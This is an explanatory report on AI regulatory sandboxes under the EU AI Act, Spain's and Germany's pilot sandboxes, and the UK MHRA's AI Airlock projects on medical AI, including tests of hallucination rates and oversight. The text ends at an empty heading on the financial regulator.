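# AI regulatory sandboxes: what they test, what regulators learn and who does the work

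## What a regulatory sandbox is and what the EU's AI Act requires

An AI regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a public authority supervises the development and testing of an AI system for a limited time under an agreed plan, usually before the system goes on sale. The company learns how the law applies to its product and has some protection from fines while it follows the authority's guidance. The authority gets a close look at technology it will later have to police. Participation is voluntary for companies, but the EU's general law on AI, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), requires every member state to provide at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027.

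The idea comes from finance. In 2015 Mark Walport, then chief scientific adviser to the UK government, proposed that new financial technology should go through something like a clinical trial, in which a drug company tests a treatment on a limited number of patients under supervision before it may sell it generally. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox along these lines in 2016. According to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, an April 2026 briefing for the European Parliament's research service, sandboxes followed in transport, energy, telecommunications and health, and the UK and Norway had them for AI products before the EU had an AI law. The European Commission included sandboxes in its first proposal for the AI Act in April 2021.

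Much of what a company would test in an AI sandbox concerns the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that make a system high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. A system can also be high-risk because it serves as a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. The provider, meaning the company or body that develops the system and places it on the market under its own name, must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. It shows that it meets them through a conformity assessment. For some systems, an outside testing organisation known as a notified body carries out the assessment, but providers of hiring software do it alone.

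### From application to exit report

The central provision, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, makes the competent authorities, the national bodies that apply the Act, responsible for the sandboxes. Member states may set one up jointly, or join an existing one if it gives them equivalent national coverage. Much of the detail has to come from an implementing act, a set of binding rules that the Act empowers the European Commission to adopt. The Commission's draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/…* (2025), has been public since December 2025.

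*Article 58* sets out the main rules for access. Any provider that meets the selection criteria may apply, alone or with the organisation that intends to use the system. The authority must decide on an application within three months. Small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, take part for free, although the authority may recover exceptional costs. Under the draft, larger firms might have to pay a fee, and the system must be new to the market or due for substantial modification.

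Under the draft, the authority also weighs the applicant's need for a sandbox, the public benefit, the novelty of the system, the potential for regulatory learning, and the proposal's "maturity and economic viability". Regulatory learning is what an authority finds out from supervised tests and uses to improve its guidance, supervision or rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, objected to the viability test in formal comments of 6 March 2026. The AI Act does not contain this test, and authorities may find it impossible to apply. The objection seems right, because an AI regulator has no particular skill in judging business plans, and the firm with the most instructive legal problem may not have the most secure revenue.

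After selection, the provider and the authority agree on a sandbox plan. Under the draft, the plan gives an end date, the objectives, the safeguards against risk and, where the risks call for it, a procedure for reporting serious incidents. It also lists the legal requirements that the project will examine. This list matters to applicants because participants remain responsible for complying with all EU law outside the sandbox's supervision.

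Once the supervised work starts, the authority explains what the Act requires and how to fulfil it, and works with the provider to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the system processes personal data, the data protection authority supervises that processing. Testing may stay in the laboratory or extend to real-world conditions with real users, in which case the authority and the provider must agree on specific safeguards. Providers can also test in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, under Article 60 of the Act, so they don't need to join one just to reach real users.

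The authority keeps its ordinary powers of supervision and correction throughout. If testing reveals a significant risk, the risk must be mitigated. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority may temporarily or permanently stop the test or the company's participation, and it must inform the AI Office, the Commission's body for applying the Act. The draft would also allow suspension for a breach of the sandbox plan.

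At the end, the participant can ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. The authority must also give it an exit report on what the two did and learned. The draft sets a two-month limit for this report. The provider may use both documents in its conformity assessment. Notified bodies, and the market surveillance authorities that check products already on sale, must take them "positively into account".

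Outsiders will see less, because an exit report becomes public only if the provider and the authority both agree. Even the Commission needs the provider's agreement to read it. The draft would allow an authority to publish key findings that contain nothing confidential, and the EDPS asked the Commission to clarify whether this power applies only when the participant does not agree to publish the full report. Annual reports are a surer source, because Article 57 requires each authority to put its report, or an abstract of it, online. The authority must also send the report to the AI Office and to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states coordinate. The reports include incidents, lessons learnt and, where relevant, recommendations for revising the Act. This duty starts one year after a sandbox is established, so a country that waits until the deadline to establish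 its sandbox will owe its first report in August 2028.

### What relief the law gives

All of the AI Act's requirements still apply to a sandbox participant. However, authorities may not impose administrative fines for infringements of the Act if the participant observes the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. By contrast, some UK schemes use or plan rule modification, which temporarily suspends or changes a legal requirement.

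The exemption from fines covers other laws only under a stricter condition. The authority responsible for the other law must have actively helped supervise the system and given guidance on compliance.

A company in a sandbox remains fully liable for damage under the ordinary liability rules, so anyone harmed by the experiment can claim compensation even if the company followed its plan faithfully. Leaving the sandbox does not create a presumption of conformity, which means authorities do not presume that the system complies. The draft adds that participation does not count as approval to place the system on the market.

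The Act attaches such a presumption to harmonised standards, technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service keeps up to date. Most of the requirements therefore have no standard yet, which makes an authority's reading of the law more valuable to providers.

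Article 59 of the Act contains special rules for reusing personal data in a sandbox to develop AI systems in the public interest. The EDPS pointed out that for all other systems, participants still need a valid legal basis in data protection law, and it asked the Commission to say so explicitly in the implementing act.

### The rules applied to a start-up

Suppose a start-up with an annual turnover of €2 million has written software that ranks job applicants but has not yet sold it. The system is high-risk because Annex III covers hiring. The start-up applies to its national sandbox together with an employer that wants to use the product, pays nothing, and gets an answer within three months. Under the sandbox plan, it must test the software first on old applications and then, for eight weeks, on live ones, with a recruiter reading every application regardless of its rank.

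Old applications are personal data, and a commercial ranking tool is unlikely to count as a public-interest system under Article 59. The start-up therefore needs an ordinary legal basis for using them, and the data protection authority joins the project. To check whether the software disadvantages an ethnic minority, the start-up may also need data on ethnicity, which has special legal protection. A new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems, whether or not they are in a sandbox, to use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards.

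Suppose the live test shows the software ranking women lower for engineering posts. The authority requires the start-up to correct this and can stop the test if the start-up cannot. An applicant who lost a job because of the ranking can sue under discrimination law, and taking part in the sandbox is no defence.

The protection from fines will matter more from 2 December 2027, when the obligations for high-risk systems in Annex III begin to apply. The start-up cannot infringe those obligations before then, so a promise not to fine it for infringing them has almost no value until that date. The AI Act's prohibitions and some other duties already apply, but most of them pose little risk for an ordinary ranking tool. Data protection law also applies in full today, and its fines, though they must be proportionate, can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Until December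 2027, the protection is therefore useful mainly because it can cover other laws, such as data protection law. The start-up gets that part of the protection only if the data protection authority has been active in the project and has given guidance.

The AI Act's own protection from fines matters only after 2 December 2027, and even then its scope is modest. The Act does not cover research and testing before market launch, except for testing in real-world conditions, so the eight weeks of live ranking are where a fine could arise. As adopted in 2024, the Act capped fines for breaching the high-risk obligations at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for small firms at the lower of the two, which would be €60,000 for this start-up. The company also loses the protection if it departs from the plan or the guidance, so the protection mainly covers cases where the company followed the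 authority's advice and that advice fell short of the law.

The start-up still has to carry out its own conformity assessment when it leaves the sandbox. Hiring software doesn't need a notified body, so there is no outside assessment for the exit report to shorten. The report may help later if a market surveillance authority asks questions.

The preamble to the 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), describes a grace period under which a system already on the market when the obligations begin may stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. A start-up that launches in the autumn of 2027 could use this exception, but it would probably not qualify for long if it kept improving its software.

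### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Those amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for member states to set up their sandboxes. The Omnibus extended that deadline by a year, to 2 August 2027. It also postponed the high-risk obligations, from August 2026 to December 2027 for Annex III uses and from August 2027 to August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Some companies may still have little time to use a sandbox before the obligations apply. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes the full three months to answer applications, the first applicants would get an answer on 2 November 2027, a month before the obligations for hiring software begin.

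The 2024 text already required sandbox authorities to involve data protection authorities where a system processes personal data. The Omnibus keeps that duty and requires the Commission's implementing act to include detailed rules on how data protection authorities take part and supervise. It also makes any real-world testing plan part of the sandbox plan, so participants don't need a separate document.

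The third change is that the AI Office may set up a sandbox at EU level for the systems it supervises itself. Article 75(1) defines two groups of these systems. The first is systems based on a general-purpose model, which can serve many different tasks, where the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. The second is AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine designated as such under EU law.

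The first group leaves out AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems that law enforcement bodies, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

This divides hiring software in an odd way. If the start-up builds its ranking tool on a model licensed from another company, the tool belongs in a national sandbox. If the model's developer sells its own ranking tool, that tool could enter the EU-level sandbox. A ranking feature inside a very large professional network could also enter the EU-level sandbox, regardless of who trained the model.

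A model could not enter the sandbox on its own in any of these cases, because Article 57 covers the development and testing of AI systems, and the Commission supervises general-purpose models under a separate part of the Act. An EU-level sandbox could examine a chatbot, including how its underlying model behaves in that product, but it would not be a scheme for testing new models before release. The AI Office must also give priority to small and mid-sized firms, but probably not many would qualify, since few train a general-purpose model and even fewer run a very large platform.

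### How far the member states have got

The most recent count available is from August 2025, when the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern found that one of the 27 member states, Spain, had a sandbox in operation. Five were setting one up, four had announced that they would, and sixteen had not communicated any plans. (These figures add up to 26, not 27.) Marcelin repeated them in April 2026 without a newer tally, but some of the sixteen have probably taken steps since Ahern's count. The AI Office has to publish and update a list of planned and existing sandboxes, which would be a better source for a count than any scholar's survey.

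The start has been slow partly because the authorities have had to design their schemes and train staff without the Commission's detailed rules. The Commission took comments on its draft rules until 13 January 2026, according to its web notice *Regulatory Sandboxes*. The draft must also go before a committee on AI before adoption, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, an information page from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator. Marcelin reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not adopted the rules, and it appears not to have done so by early December.

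The draft will need changes in any case because it still has the old deadline, does not cover the EU-level sandbox, and predates the instruction to regulate the role of data protection authorities in detail.

Besides delay, another problem is that some authorities will have more money and staff than others, and Marcelin warns that providers might choose the less stringent sandboxes. The draft does not tie a company to the sandbox of its home country. Article 58 requires that participation in one member state's sandbox have the same legal effects across the Union. This rule is meant to spare companies 27 different procedures, but it also gives them more reason to seek out a lenient authority, because that authority's exit report would count in every member state.

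The limits on the relief give companies less reason to shop around for a lenient country. An exit report is not an approval, and a market surveillance authority in a stricter country can still act against the product once it is on sale there. It is unknown whether companies will shop around. In August 2025 they could not, because only one sandbox was running.

On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a non-binding Council recommendation with common principles for all kinds of regulatory sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls it "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". The member states agreed on it on 4 December, as The Brussels Times reported in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Under the recommendation, they should set clear conditions on eligibility, liability, confidentiality and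 exit, have procedures for stopping harmful experiments, and make agreements for cross-border sandboxes. If countries follow it, their schemes will differ less and a company will gain less by choosing among them.

The framework is likely to affect AI Act sandboxes only indirectly, if at all. The Commission described it as one for "areas not yet covered by EU legislation", in a press release reprinted in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026), a Norwegian page that tracks EU law. The AI Act already covers its own sandboxes, so common rules for them would have to come from the implementing act. The draft of that act sets common selection criteria and minimum contents for plans and exit reports, but not how demanding the tests themselves must be.

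## The Spanish and German pilots

The Spanish government designed its sandbox as a pilot while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. It selected twelve AI systems for a trial run of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The trial lasted from April 2025 to June 2026, and eleven of the systems completed it. In 2025, three German authorities ran a smaller exercise, simulating a sandbox with two medical-device companies.

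### How Spain chose twelve systems

*Real Decreto 817/2023, de 8 de noviembre* (2023) set up Spain's pilot. It is a royal decree, a type of regulation that the cabinet adopts without a vote in parliament. The AI Act was not yet final, so the decree used the negotiating position that the member states' governments had taken in November 2022 as the standard for testing. It put the pilot under the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, part of the digital ministry.

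Companies and public bodies could apply if they were based in Spain, had a permanent establishment there, or belonged to a group led by a Spanish member. Participants received no payment. A system already on sale was eligible if it was going through substantial changes, and an unfinished system was eligible if it would be ready for the market by the end of the pilot.

The decree's factors for choosing among applicants include innovation or technical complexity, social or commercial impact, the transparency of the algorithm, the maturity of the system and the quality of the technical report each applicant had to submit. The secretariat also had to look for a mix of risk types and company sizes, and being a small firm or start-up counted in an applicant's favour. The decree left the weight of each factor to the call for applications.

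The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service (2024) issued the call on 20 December 2024, more than a year after the decree. It offered places for up to 12 systems, all high-risk, although the decree also allowed general-purpose systems and foundation models. The ministry received 44 applications by the end of January. On 3 April 2025 it announced a provisional selection of 12 systems in seven sectors, listed in *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025).

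| Sector | Systems selected |
|---|---|
| Essential services | Credit scoring from bank transactions (Dedomena); processing of transcribed emergency calls in Galicia (a Galician research foundation) |
| Biometrics | Age checks at vending machines (Veridas); facial recognition in crowds (Herta Security) |
| Employment | Ranking of applicants on the job site InfoJobs (Adevinta); matching of freelancers with projects (Shakers) |
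| Critical infrastructure | Monitoring of vehicles and crowds at transport sites (Imotion Analytics); cybersecurity for the remote management of electricity distribution (Loradix) |
| Machinery | Assistant that answers questions about operating instructions (Airbus) |
| Medical devices | Treatment and prevention of sleep problems at home (Bit&Brain); automated phone calls to monitor patients (Tucuvi) |
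| In vitro diagnostics | Estimates of the risk of metabolic disease from clinical and genetic data (Made of Genes) |

The mix helps regulators learn because it includes both clear and hard cases. Ranking job applicants is plainly a high-risk use, but it is less clear why an assistant that answers questions from a manual would be one, and the ministry's short description gives no reason. Airbus built that assistant on Google's Gemini model, so the pilot also included a provider that depended on another company's model.

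### What the participants did

The work began in April 2025 with training and advice. Participants learned what the AI Act requires of a high-risk system and received draft guides the organisers had written beforehand. In June the government appointed 40 independent experts from universities, professional associations and business to support the participants.

In the second phase, each provider compared its system with the requirements and adapted it. The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants, for example, might keep better logs or make it easier for a recruiter to overrule the ranking.

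In the third phase, verification, the provider assessed its own system, quality management, technical documentation and plan for monitoring the product after sale, as set out in the decree. In *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) described this work as simulated conformity assessments. They covered risk management, data traceability, human oversight and technical matters such as robustness, error rates and demographic bias.

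The self-assessment had no legal effect outside the pilot. If another law required a third-party assessment of the product, as it may for a medical device, the provider still had to get one. The body responsible for that assessment could observe the self-assessment.

The ministry had planned a one-year project, but it took about fourteen months. On 12 June 2026, the ministry held a closing ceremony and gave diplomas for the 11 systems that had completed the programme, as it reported in *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). It did not name the missing system or explain its absence.

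The state secretariat, a ministry department, ran Spain's pilot through its Directorate-General for Artificial Intelligence. AESIA supported the pilot as one of the authorities that would later supervise the market. This differs from the AI Act's model, in which a competent authority runs the sandbox and a company learns how its future supervisor reads the law.

Juli Ponce Solé, a legal scholar at the University of Barcelona, finds in *Análisis jurídico de los entornos de pruebas regulatorios (sandboxes) existentes en España* (2026) that the Spanish pilot works in much the same way as an Article 57 sandbox but does not meet the article's requirements, because the decree is older than the Act.

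### What the guides tell a provider

The pilot's main public product is a set of 16 guides published in December 2025. Two are introductory, thirteen cover technical requirements and one is a checklist tool. The organisers revised the early drafts with the participants, the experts and several authorities. The guides are not binding and are meant to help companies while harmonised standards are missing. AESIA promised to update them once the EU had adopted the Digital Omnibus.

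The second guide, which AESIA (2025) wrote for companies new to the Act, explains the main legal terms with invented examples. One is a smart insulin pump that measures a patient's blood sugar, predicts how it will change and delivers insulin automatically. Its provider must have a procedure for monitoring the pump after it goes on sale by collecting data on how the system behaves, asking the hospitals that use it for their views, and finding and correcting errors. The provider must also notify the market surveillance authority of incidents. It is a serious incident if the pump gives too much or too little insulin and a patient dies or suffers serious harm.

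Whether a system is high-risk can depend on how it is used. Cameras that recognise employees as they walk past and record their working hours are high-risk, but AESIA does not treat a system as high-risk if it only checks a worker's identity to let them into the building. A company could sell similar technology for both purposes and have the full set of obligations for only one.

This is helpful for a firm that has never read the Act, but much of it restates the law in plainer words. The insulin-pump example does not specify how often the provider should review the data or how large an error should lead to a correction. AESIA leaves the detail to the technical guides, including one on reporting serious incidents.

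The introductory guide does not report what the organisers learned from the participants' systems. AESIA wrote it partly to clear up doubts that came up during the pilot, but does not identify which passages came from those doubts. For example, the guide does not report whether Herta's facial recognition made more errors with some groups than others, or what Adevinta had to change in its ranking of job applicants.

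### Germany's simulated sandbox

The German organisers wanted to find out what running a sandbox involves before the country had to open a real one. The Bundesnetzagentur started the pilot in May 2025 with the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse. The project lasted seven months, including about five for the sandbox itself. Their final report, *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*, came out in April 2026.

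Two medical device companies took part. The authorities drew up a schedule for each one, which served as the sandbox plan. Both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data that met the legal requirements, so there was no technical testing. Instead, the companies received guidance, much of it on how the AI Act overlaps with the EU's medical device rules and data protection law. At the end, each company got an exit report with recommendations and a roadmap.

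Because the pilot lacked data, one of its clearest recommendations is that an authority should check whether suitable test data exist before admitting a project. The authority should also ask for planning documents, technical documentation and testable software. The pilot's own participants would have failed at least the data requirement. But the organisers also want sandboxes to help companies early, while a product is still easy to change, so they suggest offering different services at different stages, such as a legal feasibility study at the start and a technical check shortly before launch.

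The organisers would also be strict about the legal problem a company brings. It should be a real obstacle to innovation, matter to other firms, and be too difficult to settle by asking a lawyer. A general need for advice isn't enough. This makes sense if the main purpose is regulatory learning, because places then go to questions whose answers many companies can use. It would be less welcome to a small firm whose only difficulty is that it can't afford a lawyer.

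The report also supports asking for a business plan where necessary, partly because it helps the authority classify the legal problem. That is a better reason to ask for one than the test of economic viability in the Commission's draft, because the same software can fall under different rules depending on who uses it and for what.

Companies often expected more than the authorities could give. A sandbox authority can explain the law and its own expectations, but it does not act as the company's legal counsel, and the organisers recommend making this clear at the start. They found that an authority can help a company work out which risk category its product belongs to, and redesign the project if the company wants it in a different one. Participants also benefited from contact with several authorities at once, which showed them what each was responsible for.

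Confidentiality was a particular concern. The organisers advise agreeing in advance, in writing if necessary, on how the authority will handle company secrets. They also recommend adding to each exit report a summary that the authority can publish, so that other companies can use the results.

The report contains no figures for staff hours or costs, so another country can't use it to work out a budget. It does describe the people a sandbox needs. The authority must have staff who understand the technology and know which other authorities and experts to call on. The company must provide a contact person who has enough time and is responsible for all the relevant parts of the project.

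The organisers did not resolve how an authority can use what it learns from one company to advise a competitor without distorting the market, how sandboxes should share work and test facilities, or how their findings should reach lawmakers. The last problem is awkward in a federal country, where market surveillance authorities often sit at a lower level of government than the legislature that could change the rules.

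### How good the evidence is

Spain published more about its participants than Germany did, but less about the process. The Spanish ministry named the providers and described their products, while the German report identifies the two companies only by their industry. The German organisers were open about what had not worked, including that no testing took place, and about what they still did not know. AESIA's announcement of the guides lists the kinds of tests done in Spain but gives no results. The German report summarises the exit reports without reproducing them.

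Some of Spain's basic numbers are uncertain. The ministry counted 44 applications, but AESIA's introductory guide mentions 41 proposals, perhaps because some applications were incomplete. In April 2025 the ministry expected up to 18 small and medium-sized firms and six start-ups at the first meeting of participants, but its closing statement gives those figures for applicants.

The claims of success come from the organisers. At the closing ceremony, the Spanish secretary of state, María González Veracruz, said the participants had shown that Spain can develop and deploy AI "in safe and trusted environments". AESIA reported that the guides were helping participants prepare for compliance and improve their internal quality and safety systems. The German organisers called their simulation "interesting and fruitful in all its dimensions". The German report is not an independent evaluation, because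 the research centre that edited it, ZEVEDI, had worked on the project and has the support of the Hessian digital ministry.

Ponce Solé, a lawyer outside the Spanish pilot, analyses its legal basis rather than its results. He warns that long cooperation with companies can make a regulator too lenient in later inspections, although a focus on small firms may reduce this danger. He also considers openness an important safeguard, and complains that the documents of Spain's various sandboxes are very hard to find online. He had to rely on the ministry's press release for the outcome of the AI pilot's selection.

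It is well established that 11 Spanish systems completed the programme and that the guides exist. Judging whether the systems became safer would require error rates from before and after the pilot, or at least an account from the companies of what they changed and how much work it took.

Neither pilot could test the protection from fines, because the high-risk obligations did not apply during either one and no participant could be fined for breaching them. The German exercise was also a simulation, and Spain's decree predates the exemption in Article 57. It is still unknown whether protection from fines would make companies more open with an authority that could otherwise punish them for what they disclose.

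### Spain's next sandbox

Spain plans to replace the pilot with a permanent arrangement under a new AI law. The government approved the bill on 26 May 2026, and parliament published it as *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026) on 12 June, the day of the pilot's closing ceremony. The bill would repeal the 2023 decree and make AESIA responsible for the national sandbox that the AI Act requires. At the ceremony, AESIA announced that it would open new calls for applications under the law.

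Other authorities could open additional sandboxes, but only for the systems they supervise. AESIA would be responsible for hiring software, the data protection authorities for most biometric systems, and the Bank of Spain for credit scoring by the financial institutions it oversees. Among the pilot's participants, Adevinta, Herta and a bank using Dedomena's software might therefore each deal with a different authority. The directorate-general that ran the pilot could also open a sandbox, because under the bill it would supervise notified bodies for Annex III systems.

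The government wants to limit sandboxes to these authorities so that companies receive uniform advice that matches the criteria supervisors will later apply. Each sandbox would also have to involve the authorities that make policy for the sector and, where relevant, those that protect fundamental rights. The authority in charge would have to publish annual reports and show that it has enough resources.

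## The UK's sandboxes

The UK has no general AI law. Each regulator applies its sector's existing law to AI and uses its sandbox to test products against those rules, whereas Spain's pilot prepared companies for a general AI law. In March 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told the House of Lords that most AI systems are "regulated at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Growth Lab*, 2026). A company therefore deals with the medicines regulator if it has a medical tool and the financial regulator if it has a lending tool.

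This is unlikely to change soon. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, contained no dedicated AI bill. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC in December that a UK AI law could cut the country off from the newest models.

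### How the AI Airlock works

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI products that count as medical devices. It aims to find where the 2002 device rules fail to deal with the risks of AI. The Airlock does not suspend any rules or assess whether a product complies with them.

The MHRA received about 40 applications for its AI Airlock pilot in two weeks in autumn 2024 and chose five. One company became insolvent, and the other four finished in March 2025, according to the agency's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). Applicants needed a product ready for testing and, for any technical tests, their own data and test environment. The German authorities recommended checking applicants in a similar way after running a pilot without usable data.

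The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. It drew 51 applications and accepted seven products, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

| Phase | Product | What it does | Question for the Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | AutoImpression (Philips) | Drafts the summary of a radiology report | Can a language model write artificial test data, and can a model grade the results? |
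| Pilot | SmartGuideline (AutoMedica) | Answers clinicians' questions from official guidelines | How can a company reduce invented and inconsistent answers? |
| Pilot | OncoFlow | Summarises cancer cases and matches them to treatment guidelines | Does a model that is easier to explain perform worse? |
| Pilot | FAMOS (Newton's Tree) | Monitors other companies' AI in hospitals | Can live monitoring reveal problems before they cause harm? |
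| 2 | TORTUS | Drafts notes from conversations with patients | When does note-taking become clinical decision support? |
| 2 | Nu and Aegis (Numan) | Supports and monitors people losing weight | When does a wellness product become a medical device? |
| 2 | Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Drafts hospital discharge summaries | How should monitoring govern later updates? |
| 2 | Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye disease | How can a company monitor a tool that few patients need? |
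| 2 | DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by cancer risk | How can monitoring detect bias between skin tones? |
| 2 | PANProfiler Colorectal (Panakeia) | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | Which measures of accuracy suit such a tool? |
| 2 | Octopath | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | How should a company evaluate the tool and manage retraining? |

The agency used three kinds of test. In simulations, clinicians, regulators and technical experts met in a workshop to discuss a product and its problems. In virtual tests, the company ran its system on real or synthetic data. In real-world tests, the system ran in the setting where clinicians would use it, but its output did not affect any patient's care. Four of the seven products in the second phase went through workshops only.

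Alongside the tests, the pilot teams searched for gaps in the rules. They listed 30 to 40 relevant laws, standards and guidance documents for each project and read five to ten of them closely.

### SmartGuideline, step by step

SmartGuideline answers questions about diagnosis, drugs and referrals. A language model can hallucinate, giving a plausible but false answer, and can answer the same question differently the next time. UK law requires a device's benefits to outweigh its foreseeable risks, but the MHRA found that the standards companies use to manage those risks, such as ISO 14971, were not designed for systems whose answers can be false or inconsistent in these ways.

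AutoMedica's remedy was retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software looks up relevant passages in a database of trusted sources and the language model then writes its answer from them. The sources were guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and entries from the British National Formulary, a reference work on medicines.

The company compared SmartGuideline with ChatGPT-4o. UK doctors received random clinical questions and used one of the two systems without knowing which. The company expected ChatGPT to hallucinate in about 5% of answers and its own product in none, and calculated that it needed at least 203 answers from each to detect the difference.

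The first version of SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations in 413 tests, while ChatGPT produced six in 80. But SmartGuideline failed to answer 35 questions (8.5%), and ChatGPT answered every question it was given. Strict safety rules had made SmartGuideline bad at interpreting unfamiliar wording, and it lacked information on drugs.

The company added drug data and tested the improved version against ChatGPT, with 436 answers from each system. SmartGuideline again had no hallucinations, while ChatGPT had 23. SmartGuideline failed to answer five questions and ChatGPT three, which is not a significant difference. Whether SmartGuideline answered still depended on how the question was worded. It could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

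This is good evidence that RAG reduces hallucinations, but it doesn't show that SmartGuideline never hallucinates. After 436 answers without an error, the true rate could be as high as about 0.7%, or one answer in 150, at the usual 95% confidence level. In its recommendations, the MHRA stresses monitoring after sale because hallucinations may be too rare to appear in earlier tests.

The project then scored the clinical risk by multiplying likelihood by severity. ChatGPT scored 9 (3 × 3), a high risk, and SmartGuideline scored 2 (2 × 1), a low one. A missing answer got the lowest severity score because it gives the doctor no information to base a decision on. That score seems too low, since a doctor who gets no answer about referral criteria might fail to refer a patient who needs a referral.

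To test consistency, AutoMedica asked SmartGuideline 1,000 questions ten times each. The wording of the answers varied, but two measures of similarity in meaning were 94% and 97%. In a separate session with 19 trainee GPs, 28% of those who rated the answers saw potential for bias. They were mostly worried that the guidelines themselves did not represent diverse populations, which RAG can't correct.

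The MHRA concluded that its guidance should encourage techniques such as RAG. It also wants companies to retest the whole system after each adjustment, because a change that reduces one type of error can increase another, as happened with the first version.

In its tests, the company did not compare SmartGuideline with a doctor looking up the guideline by hand, the practice it would replace. The Airlock team helped plan the tests but never had access to the data, so it could not check their quality. In a blog post, the MHRA (2025) called the Airlock's tests and reports only a "snapshot" of the companies' wider validation work.

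### What the other projects found

Several projects examined who or what should check an AI system's output. Philips used a language model to write 4,000 artificial radiology reports and another to grade the summaries. Two radiologists reviewed 70 of the grades. They agreed with the model's score for accuracy in 75% of their verdicts and with its score for completeness in 65%. The grading model also gave higher scores to summaries that recommended further action, even when the advice was inappropriate. The MHRA warned that models checking other models may reinforce their errors, and called for independent standards of validation.

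Human checks have weaknesses too. Newton's Tree monitored how often hospital staff agreed with AI readings of chest X-rays. Agreement rose over time in Glasgow but stayed fairly stable in Leeds. The Glasgow readers were all trainees, and some worked at night. In Leeds, all four readers worked in the daytime and three had over ten years' experience. The MHRA's summary describes the Glasgow result as over-reliance on AI. The case study is more cautious, which is justified because the analysis was unfinished, each site had only four readers, and a single reader could have caused the trend.

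The same problem arose with TORTUS in the second phase. Its precision in real-world testing was 98.9%, and workshop participants expected doctors to check such a reliable tool less closely over time. The MHRA therefore recommends that companies monitor whether human oversight still works after a product goes on sale, for example by tracking how long users spend on a review and how much they edit.

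OncoFlow's developers expected simple rule-based software to be easier to explain and language models to perform better. The rule-based software proved too inaccurate to be a serious alternative, while the best language model extracted clinical data with up to 90% accuracy. The developers then added explanations to the language model. Only one of the 16 clinicians they surveyed was willing to accept a recommendation without any reasoning.

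Other findings concern a device's intended purpose, the manufacturer's statement of what the product is for. This statement determines whether software counts as a medical device and how strictly the law regulates it. TORTUS is meant to write notes, but without active safeguards about 39% of its real-world notes showed signs of content beyond that purpose, compared with 20% with safeguards.

One of those safeguards, designed to stop users from manipulating the system, worked well in virtual tests but had no significant effect in real-world tests, because real users weren't trying to manipulate it. Another, which removes hallucinations, worked in both and may explain much of the improvement. These results are a strong argument for testing outside the laboratory. They also suggest that a disclaimer is a poor way to keep a product within its intended purpose.

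Workshop participants accepted general diet advice from Numan's software as wellness support, but their view changed once the software explained a patient's own blood results and remembered them over time. Each feature may carry little risk, so a company that reviews them one by one could turn its product into a medical device without noticing.

Companies may want to improve their software often, but it is also unclear which changes need a new assessment. Panakeia compared two versions of its cancer tool and found that the newer one performed better, with the same purpose and risk class, but current guidance did not make clear how to classify the change. One solution is a predetermined change control plan, in which the company and an approved body (the British counterpart of a notified body) agree in advance which changes the company may make and what tests they must pass. NHS England designed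 such a plan for Safe Summarisation, using the same measures to monitor the tool and to decide whether an update may go ahead.

Sometimes it is hard to know what counts as a correct result. Octopath reportedly detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists, and molecular staining supported many of the extra detections. If the extra detections are correct, a test that treats the pathologists' count as the truth will record them as errors.

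The pilot led to 40 recommendations and the second phase to 31. The MHRA's priorities include guidance on change control plans, performance measures for AI diagnostics, and when software becomes a medical device. While the agency was preparing its second report, draft regulations appeared that would put change control plans into UK law for devices that need an approved body. The MHRA doesn't claim that the Airlock led to this provision.

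The slow pace of turning findings into rules has frustrated participants. Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated the second phase, found strong satisfaction with the programme, but the most consistent request was for clearer guidance and policy change. The workshop reports do not meet this request, since the MHRA says on its *AI Airlock* page that they are not formal guidance. The government has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026, and putting the findings into practice is one of its main aims.

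### What the financial regulator offers

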